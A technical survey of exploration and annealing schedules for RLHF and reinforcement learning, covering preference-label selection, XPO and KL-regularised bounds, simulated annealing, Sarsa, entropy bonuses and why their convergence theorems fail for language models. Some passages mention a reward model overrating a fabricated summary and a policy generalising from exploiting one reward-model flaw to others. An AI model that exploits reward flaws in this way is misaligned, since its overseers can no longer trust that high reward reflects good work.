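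These results are only indirect evidence about the formula's assumptions. The narrowing gap between proxy and gold reward suggests that b falls as labels accumulate, so the coefficients are not constant. The failed continuations suggest that a falls once the policy's outputs have lost variety, since a better reward model no longer helps much. Diminishing returns are consistent with the formula, because at a fixed total distance log k rises by 0.69 in the second round, 0.41 in the third and 0.29 in the fourth. A direct test would stop each round early, near d/k, and continue from there, but Wolf and colleagues ran every round to the end.

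### Choosing which responses to label

A developer can also choose comparisons for what they are likely to reveal. The usual measure is the uncertainty of the reward estimate. Suppose the scores of two responses are estimated from n comparisons between them, and the judge picks the first with probability p. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the standard error of the estimated score gap is about

1 / √(n p(1 − p))

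For evenly matched responses, the standard error is 0.2 after 100 comparisons and 0.02 after 10,000. An exploration rule can add a multiple of the standard error to a response's estimated score, an approach theorists call optimism in the face of uncertainty. If the optimistic estimate is right, the policy has found a good response. Otherwise, the new preference label corrects the estimate.

The bonus halves whenever the number of relevant labels quadruples, so its annealing schedule depends on the data collected instead of the step count. It can become negligible early for common kinds of response and stay large late in the run for a kind that nobody has compared. A temperature schedule that depends only on the step count applies the same temperature to both kinds.

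With a fixed reward model, training should instead penalize uncertainty, as in the pessimistic χPO method of Huang and colleagues. Even in iterated RLHF, the uncertainty bonus should only be used to choose which responses to label, and the policy that users receive should be trained without it.

Real responses rarely repeat, so a neural reward model has no count n to use. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, used an epistemic neural network, which takes a random index as an extra input and returns a different plausible reward function for each index. The functions agree where the labels determine the score and differ elsewhere. For each prompt, Gemini Nano generated 100 candidate responses, and one of four rules chose two of them for a simulated judge based on the larger Gemini Pro:

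- Passive exploration samples two responses from the language model and ignores the reward model.
- Boltzmann exploration favours responses with high estimated scores, without using uncertainty.
- Infomax picks the pair whose outcome the plausible reward functions disagree about most.
- Double Thompson sampling draws two plausible reward functions at random and picks the favourite of each, redrawing if they coincide.

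Double Thompson sampling reached high win rates with far fewer labels than passive exploration, and it also beat the other two rules. It picks a response only if that response might be the best, whereas infomax can waste labels on refining the score estimate of a response already known to be poor.

In the three-summary example, the fabricated summary would appear in about 10% of sets of 100 candidates. A rule that favours high scores would usually select it when it appeared, so roughly 95 of every 1,000 comparisons would be useful, instead of 2. Boltzmann exploration with a low temperature would do nearly as well here, because the reward model overrates the fabricated summary. Uncertainty estimates matter more for responses that the reward model underrates.

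The language model stayed fixed in these experiments, and the final responses came from best-of-100 sampling, which is only 3.6 nats from the reference. Active exploration improved the reward model faster within that range, but the experiments didn't test a trained policy that moves much further. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) later combined Thompson sampling with an epistemic reward model in fully online training of the language model, also with positive results.

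### Updating after every batch

Much of the same group later trained the policy as well. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) started from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and used a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro as the simulated judge. They compared labelling only the starting policy's responses, retraining from scratch every 25,600 labels, updating the policy and the learned reward model after every 64 labels, and updating them equally often while also using uncertainty to select responses.

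The full method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline training on 200,000. The offline policy was the checkpoint with the highest test-set win rate under the simulated judge, so the tenfold saving does not come from letting the offline run continue past its peak. But the saving reflects several changes combined, so it does not measure the value of exploration alone. The further figure of a thousandfold saving at one million labels is an extrapolation.

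Earlier online methods improved for a while and then deteriorated sharply. One of those changes, adding a small positive constant to every training signal, prevented this. Asghari and colleagues found that it worked better than lowering the learning rate or returning to an earlier checkpoint. Fresh labels alone therefore did not make training stable. The judge was a single consistent model, and the saving might be smaller with real raters who disagree or change their minds.

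### What coverage means, and a theorem that needs less of it

A reference policy covers another policy if it gives reasonable probability to everything that policy produces. The usual measure of coverage is a coefficient equal to the largest value of π(y)/π_ref(y) over all responses and all policies under consideration. In the three-summary example it is 1,000, because one of these policies always fabricates and the reference does so once in a thousand draws. The bounds in many RLHF guarantees grow with this coefficient. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) reports that this is true of earlier work on online learning by Xiong and colleagues.

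Without deliberate exploration, poor coverage can make learning very slow. Xie and colleagues construct a two-response example in which, with constant probability, online DPO stays at least 1/8 below the best achievable objective for up to ½ exp(1/(8β)) rounds. That is 6 rounds at β = 0.05, but about 134,000 at β = 0.01. The reference model rarely produces the better response, so a small β permits a large change from the reference, but training collects no data showing that the change is worthwhile.

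Their remedy, XPO, adds one term to the DPO loss:

α Σ log π(ỹ)

The sum runs over responses ỹ drawn from the reference, and minimising it makes those responses less likely. This is a form of optimism because the optimal policy satisfies β log π(ỹ) = β log π_ref(ỹ) + r(ỹ) − β log Z, where β log Z is the highest value the objective can reach. If r(ỹ) is fixed, lowering the probability of ỹ means assuming a larger Z, and therefore better responses elsewhere. Fitting the comparisons counteracts this assumption wherever they contradict it. Each comparison pairs a response from the current policy with one from the reference, because drawing both from the current policy can stop the method from exploring properly.

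The main theorem assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that total reward lies between 0 and R, that the set of N candidate policies includes the optimal one, and that β|log(π/π_ref)| never exceeds V. With a suitable α, after T comparisons, the best policy found satisfies with probability at least 1 − δ

J(π*) − J(π) ≤ c (V + R) e^(2R) √(C log(NT/δ) log²T / T)

where c is a constant. The proof bounds the average shortfall over all rounds, which theorists call the average regret, and the best policy can't do worse than the average. Apart from logarithms, halving the shortfall takes four times as many comparisons.

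C measures coverability, which is the same largest ratio as before but with π_ref replaced by the best possible sampling distribution. C can therefore be small even when π_ref covers some responses poorly. For the three summaries, the best distribution is uniform, so C is 3 instead of 1,000.

The theorem describes how the number of comparisons scales, but it isn't useful for planning a budget. At R = 5, the factor e^(2R) alone multiplies the required number by about 485 million. C could also be enormous for long responses. The training loss is not convex, so an optimiser may not find the minimum that the proof assumes.

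Xie and colleagues also ran XPO for three rounds on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, using labels from a learned preference model. The resulting model scored 29.4 on AlpacaEval 2 and 27.2 on Arena-Hard, two chat benchmarks, compared with 27.3 and 24.9 for the same procedure without the bonus. They warn that different random seeds can change such win rates by 3 or 4 points, so the results are consistent with a benefit from the bonus but don't establish one.

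### Faster learning under a KL penalty

The penalty itself can reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose the reward model's remaining error is e(y). Its optimal policy is then π* tilted by exp(e/β), and for small errors the divergence between the two is about Var(e)/(2β²), with the variance taken under π*. The objective falls short of its maximum by β times that divergence, so

shortfall ≈ Var(e) / (2β)

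With n well-chosen labels, the variance and the shortfall both shrink in proportion to 1/n. The number of labels needed to reach a shortfall of ε is therefore proportional to 1/(βε), compared with 1/ε² in the XPO theorem.

*Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) proves upper and lower bounds of this kind. For absolute ratings on a constant scale, its upper bound is proportional to

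max(η²D², η/ε)

times a logarithmic measure of how many reward functions are possible. Here η corresponds to 1/β, and D measures how well the reference covers the relevant responses. Coverage enters as a fixed cost that doesn't grow as ε shrinks, but that cost rises quickly as β falls. The shortfall in these results is also measured on the penalised objective, so a large β makes the target easier to reach partly by making it less ambitious.

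### Loosening the penalty as labels arrive

If the divergence that a reward model can support grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, β could fall as labels accumulate. This is an inference, because Aouad and colleagues derived that relationship for comparisons chosen without knowledge of the rewards and left adaptive collection to future work.

Adaptive collection might support a larger divergence budget. With one prompt, noiseless labels and 10,000 comparisons, comparing every pair in a fixed set finds the best of 141 responses, a divergence of 4.0 nats. A knockout tournament, in which each winner meets the next response, finds the best of 10,001, a divergence of 8.2 nats. Choosing each comparison based on the earlier ones therefore roughly doubles the useful divergence in this simple case.

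How fast β should fall is much less clear. For a normally distributed reward, a budget of K nats corresponds to β = σ/√(2K). If K is proportional to log M, going from 10,000 to a million comparisons lowers β by only 18%. The shortfall formula suggests a much faster decrease, since β could fall a hundredfold over the same range without increasing Var(e)/(2β). The XPO theorem also allows β to shrink as a power of 1/T, although β stays fixed within each run.

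The two calculations give different rates because they rest on different assumptions about unlabelled responses. The logarithmic budget assumes that labelling some responses gives no information about the rest. The shortfall formula assumes that the error keeps shrinking under the policy being trained, even as a lower β moves that policy further from the reference policy. Real reward models generalise to some extent, so the right rate probably lies between the two.

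None of these experiments tested such a schedule. Wolf and colleagues held β at 0.0001 in every round. Asghari and colleagues penalised divergence from a moving average of the policy's own weights, which lets the policy drift further from its starting point over time. That drift depends on the updates, not on how much the reward model has learned from the labels. Moving the reference after each retraining is better justified than resetting it without new labels, because the new reward model was trained on responses like the current policy's.

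Developers can also use new labels to set β more directly. Before training on a new batch, they can check how well the current reward model predicts its labels. If each pair contains one response from the policy and one from the reference, they can also estimate the policy's true win rate against the reference, with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 comparisons. They could lower β while neither measure falls and raise it when either does. Unlike a schedule based on the number of labels, this rule would respond when labels turn out to be uninformative.

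## What convergence theorems for annealing prove

Several theorems guarantee that a search reaches the best solution if its randomness or regularisation shrinks slowly enough. They cover simulated annealing, tabular reinforcement learning, and policy gradients with an entropy bonus. Each takes the objective as given, so "best" means optimal under that objective, whatever it measures.

### Simulated annealing

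Simulated annealing searches a finite set of states for the one with the lowest value of an objective function, such as the shortest tour of a list of cities. At each step it picks a random neighbour of the current state, for example a tour that differs by one small change. If the neighbour's value is no higher, the search moves there. If the value is higher by h, the search moves there with probability exp(−h/T), where T is the temperature. T controls how often the search accepts a worse state and is different from the sampling temperature of a language model.

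If the temperature T is constant and a proposal to move from one state to another is as likely as the reverse, the long-run share of time spent in state i is proportional to exp(−J(i)/T), where J is the cost. This is the tilted distribution from the KL-penalised objective, with a uniform reference, −J as the reward and T as β. A low T concentrates the distribution on the lowest-cost states, but *Simulated Annealing* (Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis, 1992) explains that the search can take excessively long to reach it when T is very small. Annealing is meant to avoid this delay by starting at a high T and lowering it slowly.

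Traps cause the delay. Suppose three states lie in a row, with costs 1, 3 and 0. The first state is a trap because its only neighbour has a higher cost, and leaving it requires a climb of 2. At T = 0.5, an attempt to climb succeeds with probability exp(−4), or 1.8%. At T = 0.1, it succeeds about twice in a billion attempts. A trap's depth is the smallest climb that lets the search reach a global optimum from it, and d* is the depth of the deepest trap that is not a global optimum.

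Hajek's theorem, from *Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing* (1988), gives the exact condition for escaping every trap. Assume that the search can get from any state to any other, that it does not move in a fixed cycle, and that the temperature never rises. The probability of being at a global optimum then tends to 1 if and only if T(t) tends to zero and

Σ exp(−d*/T(t)) = ∞

Each term is roughly the chance of escaping the deepest trap at step t. If the terms have a finite sum, the search may enter the trap and never leave. For the schedule T(t) = c/log(1 + t), each term equals (1 + t)^(−d*/c), and the sum diverges exactly when c is at least d*. The theorem concerns convergence in probability, so the search may still leave the optimum, but less and less often.

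The schedule cools slowly. Reaching temperature T takes about exp(c/T) steps, so halving the temperature squares the number of steps. With c = 1, the search reaches T = 0.05 after about 5 × 10^8 steps, which takes eight minutes at a million steps per second. With c = 2, it needs about 2 × 10^17 steps, or 7,500 years at the same speed. A developer who doesn't know d* must therefore choose between a small c, which may lose the guarantee, and a large c, which may take far too long.

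Faster schedules lose the guarantee whenever there is a trap to escape. Even T(t) = 1/√(1 + t) makes the sum finite for any positive d*. So does geometric cooling, which multiplies the temperature by a constant below 1 at each step. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis review experiments by Johnson and colleagues that used geometric cooling on four hard problems, with mixed results. For dividing a graph into two parts, annealing beat the best traditional algorithms by at most about 5% given the same computing time. For the travelling salesman problem, it consistently did worse than a specialised method.

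The theorem also gives little reason to prefer cooling to a constant temperature. In practice, a user keeps the best state found so far, so the search fails only if it never visits a global optimum. Under a logarithmic schedule with c above d*, the known bound on the probability of failure falls as a power of the number of steps. At any constant temperature, the bound falls exponentially, even at infinite temperature, where the search is a random walk. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis consider both bounds largely irrelevant to practice, because the constants in them are often larger than the number of states. With constants that large, the bounds can't establish that annealing beats checking every state in turn.

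### Exploration that becomes greedy in the limit

Simulated annealing can compute the cost of any state it visits. In reinforcement learning, the value of an action also depends on what happens afterwards, so the algorithm has to estimate it from experience. Tabular methods store a separate estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward from taking action a in state s. One such method, Sarsa, updates the estimate after each action:

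Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, a′ is the action chosen there, α is the learning rate and γ is a discount factor below 1. Because a′ is sometimes an exploratory action, Sarsa learns the value of the policy it actually follows. If exploration never fades, the estimates describe a policy that keeps making random choices.

*Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000) proves that Sarsa's estimates converge to the optimal values with probability 1 under two conditions on exploration. The algorithm must try every action in every state infinitely often, and its policy must become greedy in the limit, always choosing the action with the highest estimate. The theorem also assumes finitely many states and actions, rewards with bounded variance, and learning rates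 for each state-action pair that have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares.

A simple schedule that meets both conditions takes a random action with probability 1/n on the nth visit to a state. It makes an average of only about 14 random choices in the first million visits, but the expected total grows without limit, so the algorithm keeps trying every action. If the probability is 1/n² instead, the expected total over an infinite run is about 1.6, and the algorithm may never try some actions.

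The same reasoning leads to a logarithmic temperature schedule. Suppose the policy chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/T). Let G be the gap between the highest and lowest estimates in the state, and let N be the number of actions. At T = G/log n, even the worst action has a probability of at least 1/(Nn), and these probabilities sum to infinity. This schedule resembles the one for simulated annealing, but the algorithm can compute G from its own estimates, whereas simulated annealing requires the depth of the deepest trap, which is usually unknown.

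Exploration has to fade here because Sarsa estimates the value of the policy it follows, including the exploratory actions. The related algorithm Q-learning replaces Q(s′, a′) with the highest estimate in the next state. Its estimates converge to the optimal values even if exploration never fades, as long as it keeps trying every action in every state. Neither result gives a rate of convergence.

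### Entropy bonuses and the bias they leave

For policy-gradient methods, an entropy bonus can speed up optimisation even when there is nothing left to explore. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, proved this with exact gradients, which removes all sampling noise. Their simplest case is a one-step problem with N actions and rewards between 0 and 1. Each action a has its own logit θ(a), and the policy π is the softmax of the logits. Without a bonus, each step with learning rate η changes the logits by

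θ(a) ← θ(a) + η π(a)[r(a) − E_π[r]]

With a learning rate of 2/5, the expected reward after t steps is within 1/(m²t) of the maximum, where m is the lowest probability that the best action has at any point in the run. If the policy starts uniform over N actions, the bound is 5N²/t. The 1/t rate can't be improved, because for any learning rate up to 1 the shortfall is eventually at least Δ²/(6t), where Δ is the gap between the best and second-best rewards.

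The factor m can make a large difference, because a rare action has a tiny gradient however high its reward is. In one example, three actions have rewards 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. Starting from probabilities 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the policy is close to the optimum after 100 steps. If the first two probabilities are swapped, the policy first moves towards the action with reward 0.9 and takes more than 7,000 steps to leave it.

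Adding the entropy bonus τ H(π) makes convergence exponential. Let δ be the shortfall in the objective, including the bonus. Mei and colleagues bound δ by a constant times

exp(−2τη p_min (t − 1))

for learning rates up to 1/τ, where p_min is the lowest probability of any action during the run. The bonus keeps p_min above zero.

The bonus speeds up convergence by keeping the gradient larger near the optimum. With very small steps, δ falls at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient. Without the bonus, that length shrinks in proportion to δ as the policy approaches the optimum, so dδ/dt = −Cδ² and δ falls as 1/(Ct). With the bonus, the length is at least proportional to √δ, so dδ/dt ≤ −Cδ and δ falls at least as fast as exp(−Ct).

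However, the policy converges to one with less than the maximum expected reward, because an optimum proportional to exp(r(a)/τ) always gives some probability to worse actions. The table shows this optimum for the three-action example. The last column gives the fewest steps in which the theorem could guarantee that δ shrinks by a factor of e, about 2.7, using the largest permitted learning rate.

| τ | Probability of best action | Shortfall in reward | Probability of worst action | Steps to shrink δ by a factor of e |
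|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50.4% | 0.116 | 8.3% | 6 |
| 0.1 | 73.1% | 0.027 | 0.009% | 5,500 |
| 0.02 | 99.3% | 0.0007 | 3 × 10^(−20) | 2 × 10^19 |

A small τ removes most of the bias but makes the guarantee useless. Training may be much faster than the last column suggests, because the bound depends on the least likely action even when that action barely affects the reward.

Mei and colleagues propose two ways to remove the bias. One is to train with a fixed τ and then switch the bonus off. The biased optimum gives the best action the highest probability at every τ, so the first stage only has to bring the policy close enough to that optimum to rank the best action first. This takes on the order of exp(1/τ) log((τ + 1)/Δ) steps. After t₂ further steps without the bonus, the shortfall is at most 5/(C²t₂), where C is at least 1/N. The first stage removes the dependence on a bad starting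 policy, but the final rate is 1/t again. To decide when to switch, the developer also has to know Δ or judge by how much the policy's changes have slowed.

The other proposal is a continuous decay, τ_t = αΔ/log t, with a learning rate of 1/τ_t and a small rescaling of the logits after each step. The proof is incomplete. It bounds the shortfall by

N/t^(1/α) + C log t / exp(Σ p_min,s)

where p_min,s is the lowest action probability at step s. The first term is the remaining bias. The second is the optimisation error, and it vanishes only if the lowest probabilities have a large enough sum. But a policy that approaches the optimum must drive those same probabilities to zero.

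A rough calculation shows how restrictive this is. If the policy followed its moving optimum closely, its least likely action would have a probability of about t^(−G/(αΔ)), where G is now the gap between the best and worst rewards. The sum would then diverge only if αΔ is at least G. In the three-action example, α would have to be at least 9, and the first term would take about 2 × 10^22 steps to fall to 0.01. Mei and colleagues conjecture that values of α below 1 can in some cases make the policy converge faster than 1/t. Their simulations support this, but the bound does not prove it.

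The exponential rate at fixed τ also holds for problems with many states, provided that training can start in every state. Mei and colleagues left the case of a decaying bonus in that setting open. They also distinguish faster optimisation from better exploration. They don't consider an entropy bonus a satisfactory answer to the exploration problem, because it encourages variety without regard to which actions have uncertain value.

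### Halving the entropy weight in stages

An appendix to Lu, Aghaei and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Principled, Practical Policy Gradient for Bandits and Tabular MDPs*, turns gradual decay into an algorithm that does not need to know Δ:

1. Choose a starting entropy weight τ₀ and starting logits.
2. Halve τ.
3. Set the learning rate to η = 1/L, where L bounds how sharply the objective curves. In the one-step problem, L = 5/2 + 5τ(1 + log N).
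4. Take (2/(ημ)) log(2(1 + B)) gradient steps from the current logits, then return to step 2.

The constant μ measures how strongly the gradient pulls the policy towards the current optimum. The squared length of the gradient is at least μ times the remaining gap. B limits how much the gap can grow when τ changes.

Each stage is just long enough to keep the policy close to the optimum. Suppose a stage ends with a gap of at most Mτ, for some constant M of at least 1. Halving τ changes the objective, which can raise the gap to as much as (M + B)τ. The next stage shrinks it by a factor of 2(1 + B), to at most Mτ/2, which is again M times the current entropy weight. The shortfall in true expected reward is also at most a constant times τ, so this bound halves with every stage.

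Lu and colleagues derive the total running time by assuming, without proof, that μ shrinks only as a power of τ (μ = B₁τ^p with p ≥ 1). Under this assumption, the algorithm comes within ε of the optimum after a number of steps proportional to 1/ε^p. At p = 1, each stage is twice as long as the one before, so the seventh stage is 64 times as long as the first. At p = 2, the seventh stage is 4,096 times as long as the first. Mei and colleagues proved a bound that involves the lowest action probability, which can shrink exponentially in 1/τ. Lu and colleagues call their own assumption benign and conjecture that the proven bound is too pessimistic.

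Even at p = 1, the rate only matches that of training with no entropy bonus. When the gradient is estimated from samples with variance σ², the learning rate also decays within each stage, and the number of steps needed to reach error ε grows as 1/ε^p + σ²/ε^(2p+1), up to logarithmic factors. At p = 1, halving the target error could therefore require eight times as many steps.

In experiments on ten-action problems, staged decay had a benefit that does not appear in the convergence rates. From a uniform start, it performed about as well as training without a bonus. When the starting policy strongly favoured the worst action, it did better than training without a bonus, both with exact gradients and with samples. A fixed τ of 0.1 also escaped this bad start quickly with exact gradients, but stayed at its biased optimum. These results depended on some tuning. Lu and colleagues selected p = 1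 and B₁ = 0.01 on separate problems for the exact version, and doubled the stage lengths in the sampled version because the theoretical ones were too loose.

### Annealing along a mirror-descent flow

In *Entropy Annealing for Policy Mirror Descent in Continuous Time and Space*, Sethi, Šiška and Zhang (2024) proved convergence rates for a smoothly decaying regularisation weight without assumptions about the gradient near the optimum. In their problem, a controller steers a randomly moving state and incurs costs until the state leaves a bounded region. They assume bounded costs and noise in every direction of movement. Their regulariser is τ times the KL divergence from a fixed reference distribution over actions, so τ plays the role of β. In a one-step problem with finitely many actions and a uniform reference, this is equivalent to an entropy bonus.

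Mirror descent multiplies each action's probability by an exponential of its current advantage, which includes the regularisation term. As the step size shrinks to zero, these updates become a continuous flow, with running time s in place of a step count. In a one-step problem, this flow is the continuous form of the idealised model used earlier to compare KL-coefficient schedules.

The excess cost has two parts, optimisation error and bias. The optimisation error is the gap between the policy's value under the regularised objective and the best possible value of that objective. The bias is the difference between the best regularised value and the best unregularised one. With a fixed τ, the optimisation error is at most a constant times τ/(exp(τs) − 1), where the constant depends on the divergence between the regularised optimum and the starting policy. With N actions and a uniform reference,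 the bias is at most proportional to τ log N. Lowering τ reduces the bias but makes the optimisation error decline more slowly.

Sethi and colleagues balance the two parts as follows, where S is the total running time.

| Actions | Regularisation weight | Bound on excess cost, up to constants |
|---|---|---|
| Finite | Constant, 1/S | 1/S |
| Finite | Annealed, 1/(1 + s) | 1/S |
| General | Constant, log(S + 1)/S | (log S)^(a+1)/S |
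| General | Annealed, 1/√(1 + s) | (log S)^a/√S |

General action spaces include continuous ones, such as a range of steering angles. The last two rows assume that the bias is at most proportional to τ(log(1/τ))^a. Sethi and colleagues proved this bound with a = 1 for two classes of problem. In one, the best action in each state is unique and lies inside the permitted range, and costs vary smoothly with the action. Without the assumption, the 1/√(1 + s) schedule still converges to the optimal cost, but with no stated rate.

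For finite actions, annealing has the same rate as a well-chosen constant, but it doesn't require the developer to choose the running time in advance. For general actions, annealing has a worse proven rate. At S = 10,000 and a = 1, ignoring the unknown constants, the bounds are 0.0085 for the constant weight and 0.092 for the annealed one. These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that annealing performs worse in practice.

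The proof also depends more on regularisation when actions are continuous. Without regularisation, the bound on excess cost is 1/s times the divergence of the optimal policy from the starting policy. In a one-step problem with N actions and a uniform start, that divergence is at most log N, so the flow converges even at τ = 0. With continuous actions, the optimal policy usually puts all its probability on one point, so its divergence from any spread-out starting policy is infinite. A positive τ replaces that point with a narrow distribution whose divergence is finite.

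Cooling faster does not necessarily help. With general actions, a schedule of log(1 + s)/(1 + s) has less bias than 1/√(1 + s), but the bound on its optimisation error falls only as 1/log s. Sethi and colleagues also compared the bounds for schedules of the form 1/(1 + s)^b and found that the best exponent depended on the running time. They could not determine whether one exponent is best in the long run, because the exponentials in the bound became too large to compute.

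### Why the schedules differ so much

These methods start with an easy problem and gradually change it into the target problem. A high temperature lets simulated annealing cross barriers, and a large entropy weight keeps every action likely enough to have a useful gradient. Each small reduction in the temperature or entropy weight shifts the optimum slightly, so the previous solution is a good starting point for the next problem. How quickly either can be reduced depends on how long the method takes to settle at each level.

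Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis make this precise by replacing smooth cooling with a series of fixed temperature levels. They hold the temperature at 1/k for exp(kc) steps before lowering it to 1/(k + 1), which approximates the schedule c/log t. If there is a single global optimum, the search takes about exp(kd*) steps to settle at temperature 1/k, so each level lasts about exp(k(c − d*)) times as long as the search needs to settle. With d* = 1 and a temperature of 0.05, that ratio is about 22,000 for c = 1.5. For c = 0.5 it is only 0.00005, so the temperature falls again before the search can adjust.

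The same reasoning gives a natural schedule for each method, up to constants and logarithms.

| Method | Time to settle at a fixed level | Matching schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | exp(d*/T) | d*/log t |
| Policy gradient, using the proven bound | exp(G/τ) | G/log t |
| Policy gradient, under the assumption of Lu and colleagues | 1/τ^p | 1/t^(1/p) |
| Mirror-descent flow | 1/τ | 1/s |

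A convergence proof thus requires a logarithmic schedule when there are barriers, or when it can't rule out exponentially slow progress. The weight can fall much faster when settling takes only 1/τ time.

In the one-step flow, if the policy starts at the reference, its tilt moves towards the optimal value of 1/τ, just as it moved towards 1/β in the earlier model. Under the schedule 1/√(1 + s), the optimal tilt at s = 99 is 10 and the policy has reached 9.5. Under 1/(1 + s), the optimal tilt is 100 and the policy has reached 50. Under 1/(1 + s)², the optimal tilt is 10,000 and the policy has reached 96, close to the 99 it would reach with no regularisation. Under this last schedule the policy no longer follows the optimum, but with finitely many actions and exact gradients it still converges to the highest reward.

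The speed of decay can also determine which optimum the policy reaches. Suppose two actions tie for the maximum reward, the reference gives them equal probability, and the starting policy chooses the first nine times as often as the second. In the one-step flow, the log of this ratio is multiplied by exp(−∫τ ds). Under 1/(1 + s) the integral is infinite, so the policy ends up choosing the two equally often, whatever ratio it started with. Under 1/(1 + s)² the integral is 1, so the ratio settles at about 2.2 to 1. This policy also earns the maximum reward, but its final ratio depends on the starting one.

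When decisions follow one another, a vanishing entropy bonus also favours tied moves that have more optimal continuations. Suppose first moves A and B can both lead to the maximum reward, but A leaves three equally good ways to continue and B leaves only one. The bonus adds τ log 3 to the value of A. The softmax divides this by τ, leaving log 3, so the regularised optimum gives A three times the probability of B at every τ, however small. In the limit, each of the four best sequences has probability 1/4, so A has probability 3/4.

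## Why the annealing theorems do not carry over to neural language policies

The tabular theorems assume that training keeps sampling every option, that each option has its own parameters, and that the reward is what the developer wants to maximise. Language-model training satisfies none of these assumptions, although a fixed vocabulary and a length limit do make the set of possible responses finite, as the theorems require. Some of the gaps matter less than they first appear because training starts from a pretrained model instead of from random text, but changing the schedule cannot correct a wrong reward.

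### The number of possible responses

The entropy of a policy over N possible responses is at most log N, so an entropy bonus of weight τ changes the objective by at most τ log N. The policy that is optimal with the bonus therefore has an expected reward at most τ log N below that of the best response. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (Cen and Chi, 2023) gives the corresponding bound for multi-step problems, τ log|A|/(1 − γ), where |A| is the number of actions at each step and γ is the discount factor.

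With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 500 positions, log N is 500 × log 100,000, or about 5,756 nats. The bound guarantees a shortfall below 0.1 only if τ is under about 0.00002. A schedule of τ = 1/log t would take 10^25,000 steps to reach that value, while τ = 1/t would take about 58,000.

The bound is somewhat loose, but a uniform bonus still needs a tiny weight. Suppose e^500 of the possible strings are good answers with reward 1 and the rest have reward 0. At the optimum, the log-odds of a good answer are 1/τ − 5,256. At τ = 0.001, the policy would produce gibberish essentially every time. It would need a τ below 0.00019 to give good answers 90% of the time.

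A KL penalty does much better because it measures distance from a model that already writes sensible text. Let y* be the highest-scoring response. A policy that always gives y* has a divergence of −log π_ref(y*) from the reference, so its penalised objective is r(y*) + β log π_ref(y*). The optimal policy π* does at least as well on the penalised objective, and its penalty is never negative, so

r(y*) − E_π*[r] ≤ β × (−log π_ref(y*))

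A 500-token response whose tokens average 0.4 nats of surprisal under the reference policy has a log-probability of −200. The bound on the shortfall is 10 at β = 0.05 and 0.2 at β = 0.001. A bound of 10 guarantees nothing if the scores span only a few points.

However, the 200-nat figure applies to one exact string, and usually many wordings are equally good. If a set of responses ties for the highest score and has total reference probability q, the same argument gives a bound of β × (−log q). Dymetman derives −log q as the divergence of the filtered model from the reference.

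When a base model can already solve a problem occasionally, q is not small. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) sampled 1,024 responses from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model for each of 30 AIME 2024 problems, and at least one response was correct for 27 of them. A success rate of one in 1,024 corresponds to 6.9 nats, so the bound at β = 0.05 is 0.35. The exact formula for a binary reward is far more favourable and gives the optimal policy an accuracy above 99.999%. These rates are only approximate because the responses were sampled at temperature 0.7 with the least likely tokens removed.

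A learned reward gives graded scores, and a single odd string may have the highest one, so a usable bound has to count responses that score close to the maximum. If one reference response in 1,000 scores within 0.5 of the maximum, then at β = 0.05 the optimal policy's expected reward falls short of the maximum by at most 0.5 + 0.05 × ln 1,000, or about 0.85. The number of possible strings is therefore a serious problem for a uniform entropy bonus, but much less of one for a KL penalty toward a good reference.

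### Options that training never tries

The convergence theorem for Sarsa requires the algorithm to try every action in every state infinitely often. For a language model, a state is the prompt plus the tokens generated so far. After a few dozen tokens, a state usually occurs only once in training. A schedule that explores with probability 1/n on the nth visit to a state would therefore pick nearly every token at random, because nearly every visit would be the first.

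Even whole prompts get few visits. Cheng and colleagues trained with GRPO for 200 steps on 48,000 mathematics problems, using a rule to check the final answers. Each step sampled 16 responses to each of 512 problems, or about 34 responses per problem over the run. A kind of answer with a probability of one in 1,000 would have a 3% chance of appearing for a given problem. A specific response with a negative log-probability of 200 nats would take about 10^87 samples to appear.

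*Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an action is any number between 0 and 1, only ½ earns a reward, and the reference is uniform. The reference gives ½ a probability of zero, so the regularised optimum earns nothing at any positive regularisation weight or in the limit as the weight vanishes. The paper's convergence scheme assumes that the reference gives the best actions at least some fixed probability. A softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so language models formally satisfy this assumption, but a probability of 10^(−87) is effectively zero in a run of a few million samples.

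The best reply is that a network can generalise from the responses it samples to those it never samples. Cheng and colleagues have some evidence of this. When they trained the Qwen3 model on mathematics alone, its accuracy on BoxNet, a planning task, rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%.

They also used a language model to classify the solution methods in responses to 240 questions. Of the trained model's responses, 12.7% used a method that did not appear among the base model's 16 responses to the same question. Some of these methods may not be new, because a method that the base model uses in 5% of its responses has a 44% chance of not appearing in a sample of 16.

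The theorems require training to try good answers directly, but generalisation can help it find them without doing so. Because the theorems don't describe how a network generalises, they don't show how slowly exploration should fade when generalisation replaces repeated trials. A policy could also generalise from exploiting one flaw in a learned reward to exploiting related ones.

### Slow progress with exact gradients

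Even without sampling error, an ordinary gradient step changes a response's logit in proportion to its current probability, so a rare response gains probability very slowly. Suppose there are two responses with rewards of 1 and 0, and the better one starts with a probability p of one in a million. With very small steps, the log-odds of the better response rise at a rate of 2p(1 − p), and it takes about 500,000 units of time to become as likely as the other. Mirror descent, which multiplies probabilities directly, raises the log-odds at a constant rate of 1 and takes 13.8 units.

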